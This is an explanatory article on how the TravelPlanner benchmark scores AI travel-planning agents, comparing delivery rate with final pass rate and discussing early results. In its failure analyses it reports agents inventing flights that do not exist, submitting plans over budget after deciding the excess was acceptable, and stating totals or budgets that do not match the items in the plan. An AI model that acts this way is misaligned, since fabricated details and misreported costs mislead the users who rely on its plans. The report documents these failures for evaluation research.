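# Delivery rate and final pass rate: two measures of whether an AI agent has completed a travel-planning task

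## How agents plan trips, and how success was judged before 2024

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. It calls a tool such as a flight search, reads the result, and continues until it has an answer. Researchers have used trip planning to test such agents since early 2024, because planning a week away requires the agent to look up many facts and make them fit together. Most people can do this given time, and trained annotators needed about twelve minutes per plan on the best-known test, *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Tests of this kind produce two main results, the delivery rate, which counts finished itineraries, and the final pass rate, which counts valid ones. Agents that do well on the first often do badly on the second.

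### The loop, the sandbox and the step limit

The usual design of a trip-planning agent is based on a loop introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). The model first writes a "thought", a line or two of ordinary text about what it has found and what it still needs. It then writes an action, which is a command in a fixed format. Software outside the model runs the command and adds the result, called the "observation", to the text the model reads next, and the loop repeats. Each action $a_t$ therefore depends on the record so far, $c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$, where the $o$'s are observations. A thought only changes this record. In the original experiments on factual questions, the model had three commands: search for a Wikipedia page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer. The finish command ends the run whether or not the answer is correct.

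Most of a travel-planning agent's actions are tool calls. In the setup that Xie and colleagues built, the FlightSearch command takes two cities and a date and returns the flights between them on that day. Other tools return driving distances, restaurants, attractions, places to stay, and the cities in a given state. A notebook command saves a result, and a final planning call turns the saved notes into an itinerary. The planning call can read only the notebook, so it can't use a flight that the agent found but didn't save.

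These tools read from a sandbox instead of the live internet. The sandbox is a closed, fixed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights from March 2022. Xie and colleagues generated the air fares by multiplying each flight's distance by a random factor between 0.2 and 0.5, and they assigned real restaurant names and Airbnb listings to American cities at random. Some listings are therefore out of place, such as "Lovely 1 BD on the Upper West Side" in Grand Junction, Colorado. But every agent gets the same flights, rooms and prices, and a program can look up any hotel in a plan to check that it exists. Neither would be true on the open web, where fares change by the hour. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) recommend that agent tests in general freeze their environment at release and avoid websites that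 keep changing.

A loop also needs a stopping rule. Yao and colleagues noticed that their model sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions, and they capped runs at seven steps on one set of questions and five on another. Longer runs did not improve the results. Planning a trip takes more searching, so TravelPlanner allows 30 steps, but it stops a run early after three failed attempts in a row or when the agent keeps repeating itself. An agent that reaches the step limit delivers no plan.

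### One request, three kinds of requirement

In one of TravelPlanner's requests, a party of five in Indianapolis wants to see three cities in Colorado between 11 and 17 March 2022, on a budget of $15,100. They are bringing their pets, so the accommodation must allow animals. They would like entire rooms to themselves and hope to find Mexican, Italian, Mediterranean and Indian food.

The answer is a table with a row for each day. Each row lists the city, transport, three meals, attractions and lodging, with blanks for anything the travellers don't need, such as lodging on the day they get home. A human annotator's plan for this party starts with a 2,132 km drive to Grand Junction, continues to Alamosa and Denver, and ends with the drive back to Indianapolis. It includes four drives, 17 meals at different restaurants, ten attractions, and three lodgings over six nights, for a total of 34 choices,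 many of which limit the others.

A constraint is any condition that the plan has to meet. Hard constraints are the ones the user states, which here are the budget, the pets, the entire rooms and the cuisines. An agent can read these off the request, but meeting them is harder. The budget applies to the whole table because every meal and every night counts toward it, so an agent that picks an expensive hotel on the first day may exceed the budget by the sixth.

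TravelPlanner also checks rules that travelers would not think to state, which it calls commonsense constraints. For example, lunch on the fourth day should be in the town where the travelers are spending that day, and the trip should end back home. A plan may not include the same restaurant or attraction twice. It may not combine flying with driving the travelers' own car, since the car would be left behind in another city. It may not book a room for two nights if the minimum stay is three. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that people differ about what counts as common sense, and that their list rests on their own consensus.

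Travellers also have implicit needs, which follow from who they are. The party asked for rooms that allow pets. They also need somewhere to take the animals during the day and a way to secure them in the car on a drive of more than 19 hours, though they asked for neither. *TREK*, a later trip-planning test (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), includes tables that link 13 types of traveller to the facilities each requires. For travellers with pets, the tables list pet-friendly areas and water stations at attractions, and pet seat belts in hired cars. For disabled travellers, they list ramps, lifts and adapted bathrooms, and for families with children, cots and child seats.

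Whether a requirement is stated or implicit depends partly on how the designers word the request. In TravelPlanner, a pet-friendly room is a hard constraint because the user asks for one. In TREK, the request mentions only that the traveller comes "with pets", and the agent has to infer the need for a pet-friendly room. TravelPlanner does not score implicit needs. Its human-written plan for the Colorado party includes the Denver Zoo and the Denver Art Museum, which presumably do not admit pets, yet the plan counts as valid. The sandbox describes an attraction by details such as its name, address, telephone number and coordinates, so a program cannot check whether it admits animals.

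### Matching an answer, or checking what changed

Before TravelPlanner, designers of agent tests mostly scored success in one of two ways. The simpler was to ask a question with one right answer and check the agent's reply against it. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) has 466 questions that take some research but can be answered with a number or a few words. One asks how many people enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, according to the US National Institutes of Health website; the answer is 90. A program standardizes the format of the reply and checks whether it matches, which is fast and leaves little room for dispute.

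Exact matching can count a correct answer as a failure because of its wording. In *ReAct*, Yao and colleagues checked by hand a sample of runs that exact matching had marked as failures, and found that in 29% of them the model had given the right answer in words that did not match the label.

The second way suits tasks where the agent has to do something. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and wrote 812 tasks to carry out on them. When the task was to find information, they compared the agent's answer with a reference answer, as in GAIA, or had GPT-4 judge whether the two meant the same. For the other tasks, they wrote small programs that inspect the site. If the agent has to ask on the New York forum whether one needs a car there, the program finds the newest post and checks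 that it is in the right forum and contains the words "a car in NYC". The agent can reach that result by any route. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24%.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which appeared a few months after TravelPlanner, is the purest case of this approach. The agent acts as a customer service clerk for an airline or a shop and talks to a simulated customer. The benchmark then compares the company's database with the state it should be in. This works because the designers worded each customer's instructions so that only one outcome is correct under the company's rules, as *MUA-RL* (2025) points out.

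Comparing end states does not distinguish a proper refusal from silence. Some of the airline customers in τ-bench ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the correct outcome is then an unchanged database. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that only returned empty replies, and it succeeded on 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

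*ToolLLM* (2023), a test of agents that call commercial web services, was an early attempt to separate finishing a task from doing it well. Its "pass rate" measured how often an agent completed an instruction within a limited budget, and its "win rate" measured how often one solution beat another in a direct comparison. ChatGPT made both judgements, agreeing with human annotators 87.1% of the time on the first and 80.3% on the second. Despite its name, this pass rate is closer to the delivery rate used in the travel tests than to their final pass rate. A language model's opinion, even if it is usually right, also cannot establish that a flight exists or that a plan's sums are correct.

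### Why an itinerary fits neither method

Many different plans would satisfy the Colorado party. TravelPlanner's sandbox holds 9,552 restaurants for 312 cities, or about 30 per city, and the human-written plan has six meals in Denver. Six meals can be chosen from 30 restaurants without a repeat in 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 ways, which is more than 400 million, not counting the choices of attractions and accommodation. Budget and cuisine rule out some of these combinations but leave far too many to list.

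Comparing end states has the same problem. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a test of this type include every state that would count as success, but nobody could list them all for a week in Colorado. In the WebArena task closest to planning an itinerary, the agent has to find Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, locate them on a map, work out an efficient route and save it in a file. A program then checks the file's contents. This task has far fewer right answers than planning a week's holiday, which also involves choosing meals and places to stay.

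A travel plan can be unusable even when nearly every item in it is fine on its own, so scoring a plan by its resemblance to a good one can overrate it. A plan that matched a good one on nine points out of ten would score 90%, even if the tenth made the trip impossible. In one failure that Xie and colleagues describe, the agent booked an 8:20 a.m. flight out of Houston and then scheduled a museum, a park and lunch in Houston for the same day. In another, a three-day trip from Oakland to Tucson ended in Tucson, with no dinner or bed for the last night and no way home.

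The more choices a plan involves, the less likely an agent is to get them all right. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent gets each of the 34 choices in the Colorado plan right 97% of the time, and that errors are independent. The chance that the whole plan has no errors is 0.97 to the power of 34, or a little over a third.

Xie and colleagues therefore wrote a program that tests an agent's plan against each rule instead of comparing it with a model answer, so any of the millions of good plans can pass. The data still includes the human-written plan to show that the request has at least one solution. An agent can fail to produce a plan or can produce a bad one, so there are two separate things to count.

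The delivery rate is the share of requests for which the agent delivers a finished plan within the step limit, whether or not the plan is valid. The final pass rate is the share of all requests that end in a plan meeting every constraint the benchmark checks. In *Planner-R1*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-5 on TravelPlanner's 1,000 test requests. The model delivered a plan for 99.8% of them, but its final pass rate was 21.2%.

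## TravelPlanner's definitions of delivery and passing, February 2024

Xie and colleagues released TravelPlanner in February 2024, defining both rates and publishing the scripts that compute them. Later papers have kept the names but have not always counted the same things, so anyone comparing results needs to know how the original scoring works.

### The requests and the plans behind them

TravelPlanner's 1,225 requests vary in trip length and difficulty. A three-day trip covers one city, a five-day trip covers two cities in one state, and a seven-day trip covers three cities in one state. On the five-day and seven-day trips, the agent also has to choose the cities. Most of the records behind the six search tools are flights, and about 38,000 are other kinds of records.

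Easy requests are mostly for one traveller with a budget and no other hard constraint. Medium requests are for two to eight people and add one constraint on cuisine, room type, or what the lodging must allow, such as smoking. Hard requests, such as the Colorado party's, combine the budget with three further constraints, which may include a ban on flying or driving.

Xie and colleagues drew the cities and dates at random and had GPT-4 put each set of details into ordinary English. Twenty graduate students then wrote a plan for each request, at an average of $0.80 per plan. The researchers accepted a plan only if it passed the script that would later score the agents, so a final pass rate of 100% is possible in principle. How often people would pass at the first attempt is unknown, because the collection contains only plans that passed.

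The researchers first set the budgets by rules of thumb, which risked giving the travellers so much money that they could afford almost any hotel. They therefore reset each budget using the cost of the students' plan for that trip, which left fewer valid plans to find.

Of TravelPlanner's 1,225 requests, 45 are for training, 180 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. A single plan can therefore change the delivery rate or final pass rate by 0.56 of a percentage point on the validation set and 0.1 on the test set.

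Agents can take the test in two modes. In two-stage mode, the agent finds the information with its tools and then plans. In sole-planning mode, it receives the cities from the human plan, along with the flights, restaurants and rooms it might need. Scores from the two modes are not comparable, since sole-planning mode removes the searching and the choice of cities.

### From text to table to score

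The agent answers in ordinary text, arranged by day, and GPT-4-Turbo converts the answer into a day-by-day table. GPT-4-Turbo has instructions to replace vague entries such as "eat at home" with a dash and to write each attraction as a name and a city. The scripts, rather than GPT-4-Turbo, judge the plan.

This conversion could affect the result. The instructions also tell GPT-4-Turbo to make the day's city match the destination in the transport column, which might hide a contradiction in the agent's text. On OSU NLP Group's *TravelPlanner Leaderboard*, the public ranking for the benchmark, entrants submit plans already in table form, so they are responsible for any conversion errors.

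The scripts check eight commonsense constraints and up to five kinds of hard constraint.

| Constraint | Kind | What the plan must do |
|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | Commonsense | Use only flights, restaurants, attractions and lodging that exist in the database |
| Complete information | Commonsense | Leave out nothing essential, such as a bed for the night |
| Within current city | Commonsense | Keep each day's activities in that day's city or cities |
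| Reasonable city route | Commonsense | Move between cities in a way that makes sense |
| Diverse restaurants | Commonsense | Use no restaurant twice |
| Diverse attractions | Commonsense | Visit no attraction twice |
| Non-conflicting transportation | Commonsense | Avoid combinations such as flying and driving one's own car |
| Minimum nights stay | Commonsense | Stay in each lodging for at least as many nights in a row as it requires |
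| Budget | Hard | Cost no more than the user's limit |
| Room rule | Hard | Use lodging that allows the pets, young children, visitors, smoking or parties in the request |
| Room type | Hard | Provide the kind of room the user wants, such as an entire or private one |
| Cuisine | Hard | Include every cuisine the user names |
| Transportation | Hard | Avoid flights, or avoid self-driving, if the user asks |

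All eight commonsense constraints apply to every plan, but a hard constraint applies only if the request mentions it. A plan therefore gets nine checks if the request is easy, ten if it is medium and twelve if it is hard. The test set has 348 easy, 333 medium and 319 hard requests, which makes 8,000 commonsense checks and 2,290 hard-constraint checks.

The minimum stay fits poorly under "common sense", because it is a condition in the listing that general knowledge wouldn't reveal. *ATLAS* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a travel-planning system from Google Cloud, instead groups it with the explicit constraints in its formal definition of the problem.

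To check the budget, the scripts calculate the cost from the database and ignore any total the agent gives. They multiply fares and meal prices by the number of people, and count one private car for every five travellers or one taxi for every four. They charge nothing for attractions, and if a party is too large for one unit of its lodging, they charge for as many units as it would need.

Sold-out flights and cities with no listed attractions also make planning harder. Xie and colleagues call these environment constraints but do not score them separately. An agent that handles them badly tends to invent details or leave gaps in the plan, which then fails the sandbox or completeness check.

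Agents are supposed to meet the commonsense constraints without seeing the list. The OSU NLP Group leaderboard rules forbid entrants from hand-writing commonsense hints into their prompts, because an agent that depends on such hints might do well only on this benchmark. In the original experiments, however, the sole-planning prompt for two of the agent designs included a hint that attractions and meals should be diverse, which reveals two of the eight constraints.

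### What counts as delivered

A plan that Xie and colleagues count as delivered can be wrong in every respect. In one run, an agent looked for flights from Syracuse to Georgia in March 2023, although the request was for March 2022 and the sandbox has no flights for 2023. After repeated searches found nothing, it planned the trip anyway with an invented flight, F1234567, and this counts as a delivered plan. Gemini Pro tended to refuse to plan when it had not found enough information, and a refusal counts as a failure to deliver. An agent that makes up a flight therefore scores higher on delivery rate than one that admits it has not found any.

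The 30-step limit is also tight for the longest trips. The reference figures for a seven-day trip are four flight searches, four distance searches, and three searches each for restaurants, attractions and lodging, or 17 in all. Saving each result to the notebook takes another step. With one search for the cities in the state and one call to write the plan, the total is 36, so an agent that compares the prices of flying and driving for every leg would run out of steps. An agent that looks up only one of the two for each leg needs 28.

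In sole-planning mode, an agent that writes its plan in one go cannot get stuck searching, and GPT-4-Turbo delivered 100% of its plans that way. A high delivery rate in this mode therefore shows little more than that the model answered.

### The formulas

Let $N$ be the number of requests, $D$ the number for which the agent delivers a plan, and $V$ the number for which it delivers a plan that passes every check. Then

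$$\text{delivery rate} = \frac{D}{N}, \qquad \text{final pass rate} = \frac{V}{N}.$$

Between these two, Xie and colleagues report a micro and a macro pass rate, once for the commonsense constraints and once for the hard ones. Number the plans under evaluation from 1 to $n$. Let $k_i$ be the number of constraints of one kind that apply to plan $i$, and $s_i$ the number of those that it satisfies. Then

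$$\text{micro pass rate} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_n}{k_1 + k_2 + \dots + k_n}$$

$$\text{macro pass rate} = \frac{\text{number of plans with } s_i = k_i}{n}$$

The micro rate is the share of constraint checks that an agent's plans pass, and the macro rate is the share of plans that pass every check. An agent whose plans always break the same one of the eight commonsense rules, and no others, has a micro rate of 87.5% and a macro rate of zero. Xie and colleagues found a similar gap in a simple program they included for comparison, which uses no language model and takes the cheapest flight, room and meal at each point. It delivered every plan and passed 72% of the commonsense checks on the test set, but none of its plans passed all eight.

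The formulas don't specify whether $n$ includes requests for which the agent delivered no plan, but the published results show that it does, so a missing plan counts as a failed one. In two-stage mode, Gemini Pro delivered plans for 391 of the 1,000 test requests, and its macro pass rate for hard constraints was 0.1%. One plan out of 391 would be 0.26%, so 0.1% must be one out of 1,000.

As a result, the micro and macro rates partly measure delivery. Mistral-7B, a small open model, delivered plans for 7.0% of requests and had a commonsense micro pass rate of 4.8%. The figures for GPT-4-Turbo were 93.1% and 63.3%. Because every plan faces the same eight commonsense checks, dividing the micro rate by the delivery rate gives the micro rate among delivered plans, which is 69% for Mistral-7B and 68% for GPT-4-Turbo. The few plans that Mistral-7B delivered followed the commonsense rules about as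 well as GPT-4-Turbo's did, although it may have delivered them mainly for the easier requests.

### The gate before the hard constraints

The scripts check a delivered plan's hard constraints only if it passes two of the commonsense checks, "within sandbox" and "complete information", according to the project website of OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University research group that hosts the benchmark. The scripts cannot look up the price or rules of a hotel that is not in the database, and the cost calculation adds nothing for it. Without this requirement, a trip made up entirely of invented flights and rooms would be counted as costing $0 and would meet any budget.

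Plans that fail at the gate count as failures in the hard-constraint macro rate. The website describes them as excluded from the hard-constraint calculation, but Gemini Pro's macro rate of 0.1% shows that the denominator is still 1,000.

This lowers the hard-constraint rates considerably when agents do their own searching. In two-stage mode, GPT-4-Turbo produced a plan that passed the sandbox check for only about 34% of the test requests. Its macro pass rate for hard constraints therefore could not have exceeded 34%, however closely its plans followed the users' wishes, and was 5.5%. The micro rate was 10.5%, or about 240 of the 2,290 hard checks. If the micro rate also treats skipped checks as failures, the scripts ran at most about 770 of those checks, and GPT-4-Turbo passed at least 31% of them, which is still poor but about three times the published rate. Much of the apparent failure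 to meet users' requirements was a failure to find real flights and rooms.

The gate does not affect the final pass rate, because a plan that fails the gate has already broken a commonsense rule and could not have passed.

### A plan that reads well and fails

Suppose two friends in Cleveland ask for a three-day trip to Nashville from 10 to 12 March 2022. They have a budget of $1,400 and want an entire place to themselves. This would be a medium request because it has a budget and one other hard constraint. The agent delivers the following plan, with names and prices invented for this example. Fares and meals are per person.

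| Day | Transport | Meals | Attractions | Lodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Morning flight to Nashville, $140 | Lunch at Blue Kettle, $20; dinner at Corner Grill, $35 | City museum | Garden Flat, $260 |
| 2 | – | Breakfast at Early Bird, $15; lunch at Noodle Bar, $25; dinner at Old Mill, $40 | Botanical garden; art gallery | Garden Flat, $260 |
| 3 | Afternoon flight to Cleveland, $150 | Breakfast at Bread Room, $15; lunch at Taco Stop, $20 | Riverside park | – |

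Everything in the plan is in the sandbox, and no restaurant or attraction appears twice. The friends have a place to stay both nights and a flight home. But Garden Flat, an entire home that sleeps two, has a minimum stay of three nights, and they are staying for two. The plan also costs too much, at $1,440 in total. Flights for the two of them cost $580, meals $340 and the flat $520.

| Measure | Result for this plan | Score |
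|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The agent delivered a plan | 100% |
| Commonsense, micro | 7 of 8 constraints | 87.5% |
| Commonsense, macro | Fails the minimum stay | 0% |
| Hard, micro | 1 of 2 constraints | 50% |
| Hard, macro | Fails the budget | 0% |
| Final pass | Fails two of ten constraints | 0% |

The friends could find the overspend by adding up the prices, but the plan doesn't mention the minimum stay, so they would learn of it when they tried to book. Both problems come from the agent's choice of lodging. If it had picked an entire flat at $230 a night with a two-night minimum, the trip would have cost $1,380 and the plan would have passed every check.

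Xie and colleagues found both mistakes in real runs. For a party of three going to Atlanta, an agent booked two nights in a house with a three-night minimum. The house also barred children under 10, although the request had asked for somewhere that allowed them. In another run, an agent calculated that its plan for a trip from Detroit to San Diego cost $3,247, against a budget of $3,000. It switched to a cheaper lunch and then a cheaper breakfast, which cut the total to $3,216, but it didn't change the flights or the room, which made up most of the cost. It then reasoned that a small excess might be acceptable and submitted the plan.

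### How the two rates are related

A plan cannot pass unless the agent delivers it, so $V \le D$, and the final pass rate can never exceed the delivery rate. As long as the agent delivers at least one plan, the final pass rate also splits into two factors:

$$\frac{V}{N} = \frac{D}{N} \times \frac{V}{D}$$

The last factor, $V/D$, is the share of delivered plans that are valid. Benchmarks seldom report it, although it is the figure that matters to someone who already has a plan. An agent that delivers plans for 40% of tasks and gets half of those plans right has a final pass rate of 20%, the same as an agent that delivers a plan for every task and gets a fifth of them right.

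The gap between the two rates, $(D - V)/N$, is the share of requests that end in an invalid plan. GPT-5 has a delivery rate of 99.8% and a final pass rate of 21.2%, so its gap is 78.6 percentage points. Only 0.2% of its requests ended with no plan, so delivering plans for those too could raise its final pass rate by at most 0.2 percentage points.

The macro rates also limit the final pass rate. The final pass rate cannot exceed the lower of the two, because a valid plan has to satisfy both kinds of constraint, and it cannot fall below their sum minus the delivery rate. If an agent delivers every plan, and 50% satisfy all the commonsense constraints while 60% satisfy all the hard ones, then between 10% and 50% satisfy both. The exact figure depends on how many plans fail both kinds of constraint.

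### How "delivered" has changed since

Researchers have since used "delivery rate" for several different tests. Choi and colleagues ran their experiments on TravelPlanner's requests but allowed every system up to 120 tool calls, whereas the original agents had 30 steps. An agent that needs 36 steps to research a seven-day trip would deliver nothing under the 30-step limit but could finish under the 120-call limit. Leaderboard entries contain only the request and the finished plan, so the leaderboard's scoring cannot account for how many steps an agent took.

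Other evaluators count a plan as delivered only if it follows a required file format, so a sensible itinerary with a missing field counts as undelivered. Some systems plan with a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying formally written constraints. For these systems, delivery can mean that the solver found a plan within a time limit. A low delivery rate may therefore mean that the agent lost track of the task, the model made formatting errors, or the search needed more computing time.

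The denominator can change too. Choi and colleagues describe their macro and final pass rates as percentages of delivered plans, which would make their final pass rate $V/D$, but at least some of their figures do not fit that description. One of the systems they tested, PMC running on Claude Sonnet 4, delivered 96.67% of its plans (174 out of 180) on the validation set. Its final pass rate was 14.44%, which is 26 out of 180. No whole number of plans out of 174 gives that percentage, so for this system, at least, they seem to have divided by all requests, as Xie and colleagues did.

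The choice of denominator hardly matters for recent agents, because they deliver nearly all their plans. For PMC, it makes a difference of half a percentage point. For Gemini Pro in early 2024, which delivered 39.1% of its plans, dividing by delivered plans would multiply every macro and final pass rate by about 2.6. A final pass rate calculated as a share of delivered plans can be multiplied by the delivery rate to make it comparable with the original.

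A final pass rate based on all requests is safer to compare between papers, at least when their definitions of delivery differ only over format. Suppose an agent writes plans for 900 of 1,000 requests. Of these plans, 200 are valid, and 100 of the invalid ones are in the wrong format. If badly formatted plans count as delivered, the delivery rate is 90% and the pass rate among delivered plans is 22%. If they don't count, the delivery rate is 80% and the pass rate among delivered plans is 25%. The final pass rate is 20% in both cases.

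Limits on steps or time are harder to correct for, because they affect which plans the agent can finish. If one agent passes more often with 120 tool calls than another does with 30, the first may be the better planner, or it may only have had longer to search. The published rates alone are not enough to tell which is true, so the two agents would have to run under the same limit.

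## The first results: 93% of plans delivered, 0.6% valid

The scores Xie and colleagues published with TravelPlanner in February 2024 were far below GPT-5's later 21.2%. GPT-4-Turbo, one of the strongest models of the time, did its own searching and delivered plans for 931 of the 1,000 test requests, but only six of those plans were valid. The other four models that did their own searching produced no valid plans.

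| System | Mode | Delivery rate | Final pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | Two-stage | 93.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Two-stage | 91.8% | 0% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Two-stage | 51.2% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro | Two-stage | 39.1% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Two-stage | 7.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | Sole-planning | 100% | 4.4% |
| Gemini Pro | Sole-planning | 93.7% | 2.1% |
| Mixtral-8×7B | Sole-planning | 99.3% | 0.7% |
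| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Sole-planning | 100% | 0.6% |
| Greedy search (no language model) | – | 100% | 0% |

In two-stage mode, GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered almost as many plans as GPT-4-Turbo, but none of its plans were valid. GPT-4-Turbo failed on 994 requests, delivering an invalid plan for 925 and no plan for 69.

Greedy search is a simple program that always takes the cheapest option. It picks the restaurant with the lowest average price, so it presumably chooses the same one repeatedly, which breaks the rule against repeats. But it met all the user's stated requirements for 31.8% of requests, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4-Turbo with all the information supplied and 5.5% with tools. Choosing the cheapest options helps meet the budget, which is the only stated requirement in most easy requests.

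### Why agents stopped without a plan

Xie and colleagues sorted the errors agents made while using the tools. For GPT-4-Turbo, invalid actions made up 37.3% of the errors and repetitive loops another 6.0%. The agent often repeated a command after receiving a message that the command was invalid or had found nothing. The other models also supplied wrong details with their commands, a mistake GPT-4-Turbo mostly avoided.

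A well-formed search could still fail because of a wrong date, such as March 2023 instead of March 2022. In one case, GPT-4-Turbo carried out every earlier step correctly but then kept searching with the wrong date until the run stopped. *Interactive Speculative Planning* (Hua, Wan and colleagues, 2024) contains the same mistake: it illustrates the benchmark with a trip from Cincinnati to Norfolk in March 2022, but its sample action is a flight search for 12 March 2023.

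Stronger models could also deliver fewer plans. *A Human-Like Reasoning Framework for Multi-Phases Planning Task with Large Language Models* (Xie and Zou, 2024) presents an agent that outlines the route, gathers information and then plans one day at a time, with a limit of 45 steps. On the 180 validation requests, GPT-3.5-Turbo delivered every plan and GPT-4-Turbo only 91.7%. GPT-4-Turbo failed to deliver mainly because it used the same tool three times in a row, most often the accommodation search. It kept looking for a single room that would hold the whole party and did not consider booking several. Xie and Zou suspect that its stronger reasoning led it to overcomplicate the task.

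GPT-4-Turbo nevertheless produced 12 valid plans out of 180, compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo's four, so ranking the two models by delivery rate would put the worse planner first.

Extra deliberation sometimes lowered the delivery rate even when the agent had nothing to search for. In sole-planning mode, Xie and colleagues tried GPT-4-Turbo with *Reflexion*, a method in which the model reviews its failed attempts before trying again. The agent could also ask for the cost of each day's plan. It delivered plans for 80.6% of the validation set, compared with 100% when GPT-4-Turbo wrote the plan in one go. In the run that Xie and colleagues describe, the agent noted that it needed to cut costs and then chose items apparently at random, some of them more expensive.

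It met all the hard constraints for 40.0% of requests, up from 22.2%, but met all the commonsense constraints for 6.1%, down from 17.2%. The final pass rate fell from 4.4% to 3.3%, a difference of two plans.

### Invented, mixed-up and missing entries

In two-stage mode, much of what GPT-4-Turbo invented was information it had never looked up. Xie and colleagues counted the search results that the agent saved to its notebook for the final planning call. A seven-day trip has four legs between cities, but GPT-4-Turbo saved an average of only 0.8 flight searches and 1.2 driving distances, enough to cover at most half of the legs. It did better on lodging, with an average of 2.5 searches for three cities.

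The planning call then had no data for the remaining entries, so it either made them up or left them blank. Only about 55% of requests ended in a plan with all the essential information.

Later benchmarks describe similar behaviour. In *VeriTrip* (2026), where agents gather facts from web pages, they sometimes found a detail that did not match the user's requirements and put it in the plan instead of searching again. *TravelEval* (2026) includes a seven-day plan by GPT-4o that leaves out days four to six but reports a total cost of 4,200 yuan, exactly the user's budget. The model had reasoned step by step before giving this plan. When it answered directly, it produced a complete plan for 4,130 yuan.

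In sole-planning mode, where the agent is given all the information it needs, about 24% of GPT-4-Turbo's plans still contained something that was not in the sandbox. Some of these errors were mix-ups, such as giving the outbound and return flights the same flight number. The supplied information runs from about 9,000 to 49,000 characters per request, much of it in tables, according to TravelPlanner's dataset page on Hugging Face. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models lose track of details in the middle of so much text.

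### Rules that no single step reveals

An agent can check that a restaurant exists when adding it to the plan, but whether the plan meets the budget or a lodging's minimum stay depends on later choices. For instance, a lodging with a two-night minimum is acceptable only if the route keeps the travellers in that city for at least two nights.

Xie and colleagues attribute these failures to the way language models produce text. A model writes a plan from beginning to end, one piece at a time, and does not work out where different options would lead before choosing one. The researchers recommend methods that let an agent revise earlier choices or estimate a choice's consequences in advance.

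Both problems still occur in models newer than those of 2024. In one of *TravelEval*'s cases, the agent reported a total of 2,930 yuan against a budget of 3,000, but the items in its plan added up to 5,420, including 4,000 for flights between cities.

*HiMAP-Travel* (2026) describes a system in which separate agents plan separate days. Its analysis of 637 failures on TravelPlanner's test set attributes 87 of them, or 13.7%, mainly to minimum-stay rules. In one of these, the system booked a room in Charlotte with a two-night minimum when the travellers had one night left. An agent responsible for a single day had no information about whether that night was the last.

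### Failures of search and failures of planning

Comparing the two modes helps to separate what goes wrong in searching from what goes wrong in planning. Xie and colleagues give GPT-4-Turbo's pass rate for each constraint at each level of difficulty. Averaged over the 1,000 test requests, the rates for the nine constraints that apply to every request are:

| Constraint | Two-stage | Sole-planning |
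|---|---|---|
| Within sandbox | 34.2% | 75.7% |
| Complete information | 54.7% | 95.7% |
| Within current city | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| Reasonable city route | 48.2% | 99.4% |
| Diverse restaurants | 84.4% | 89.6% |
| Diverse attractions | 92.9% | 100% |
| Non-conflicting transportation | 75.3% | 67.6% |
| Minimum nights stay | 48.0% | 32.2% |
| Budget | 7.7% | 32.7% |

Given the information, GPT-4-Turbo left far fewer gaps in its plans and almost always produced a sensible route, although it no longer had to choose the cities itself. The weaker models mainly improved their delivery rates. Gemini Pro's rose from 39.1% to 93.7% and Mixtral's from 51.2% to 99.3%, but their final pass rates reached only 2.1% and 0.7%.

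GPT-4-Turbo failed on 956 of the 1,000 requests even when it was given all the information it needed, so better searching alone would have done little for its final pass rate. Many plans with invented hotels would instead have had real hotels that cost too much or required a longer stay than planned.

GPT-4-Turbo did worse on two constraints, transportation and minimum stay, when it had all the information. This is probably because the scripts have less to check when a plan is incomplete or contains invented details. An invented hotel has no minimum stay on record, and a plan that leaves out the return journey cannot combine a drive out with a flight home.

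### The arithmetic of joint constraints

GPT-4-Turbo passed most of the individual checks in sole-planning mode, yet few of its plans passed all of them. The easy requests, which get nine checks each, show how this happens. For these requests, GPT-4-Turbo's commonsense pass rates, in the order of the table above, multiply to

$$0.764 \times 0.945 \times 0.891 \times 0.994 \times 0.911 \times 1.000 \times 0.601 \times 0.374 \approx 0.131$$

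or about 13%. The budget rate was also 37.4%, and including it gives

$$0.131 \times 0.374 \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The actual final pass rate for easy requests was 8.0%. In numbers of plans, the calculation predicts 17 valid ones out of 348, and GPT-4-Turbo produced 28.

Multiplying the rates gives the right answer only if the constraints are independent, meaning that a plan that meets one is no more or less likely to meet another. Suppose half of an agent's plans meet the budget and half meet the minimum stay. If the two constraints are independent, a quarter of the plans meet both. If every plan that meets one also meets the other, half meet both, and if every plan that meets one fails the other, none do.

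The budget result depends on the sandbox and completeness checks, because only plans that pass both can meet the budget. If those two checks are independent of each other, about 72% of the easy plans passed both (0.764 × 0.945). The 37.4% that met the budget were all among these, so the budget rate for plans whose budget the scripts checked was about 52%. Using 52% in place of 37.4% raises the prediction from 4.9% to 6.8%, or about 24 plans. The remaining difference of four plans is small enough to be chance.

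Some of it may also be real. Successes on the budget and the minimum stay would tend to occur together because an agent is more likely to meet both in a city with plenty of cheap rooms that accept short stays.

The same calculation fits two-stage mode much less well. The nine rates for easy requests multiply to 0.16%, but the actual rate was 1.1%, or four plans. The results depend on one another here, both because of the rule about the budget check and because an undelivered plan fails every check at once. Failures are therefore concentrated in fewer plans than independence would imply, so more plans pass every check.

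However the results on different constraints are related, the final pass rate cannot be higher than the lowest pass rate on any single constraint. For easy requests, that lowest rate was 37.4%, which was the rate for the minimum stay and the budget each.

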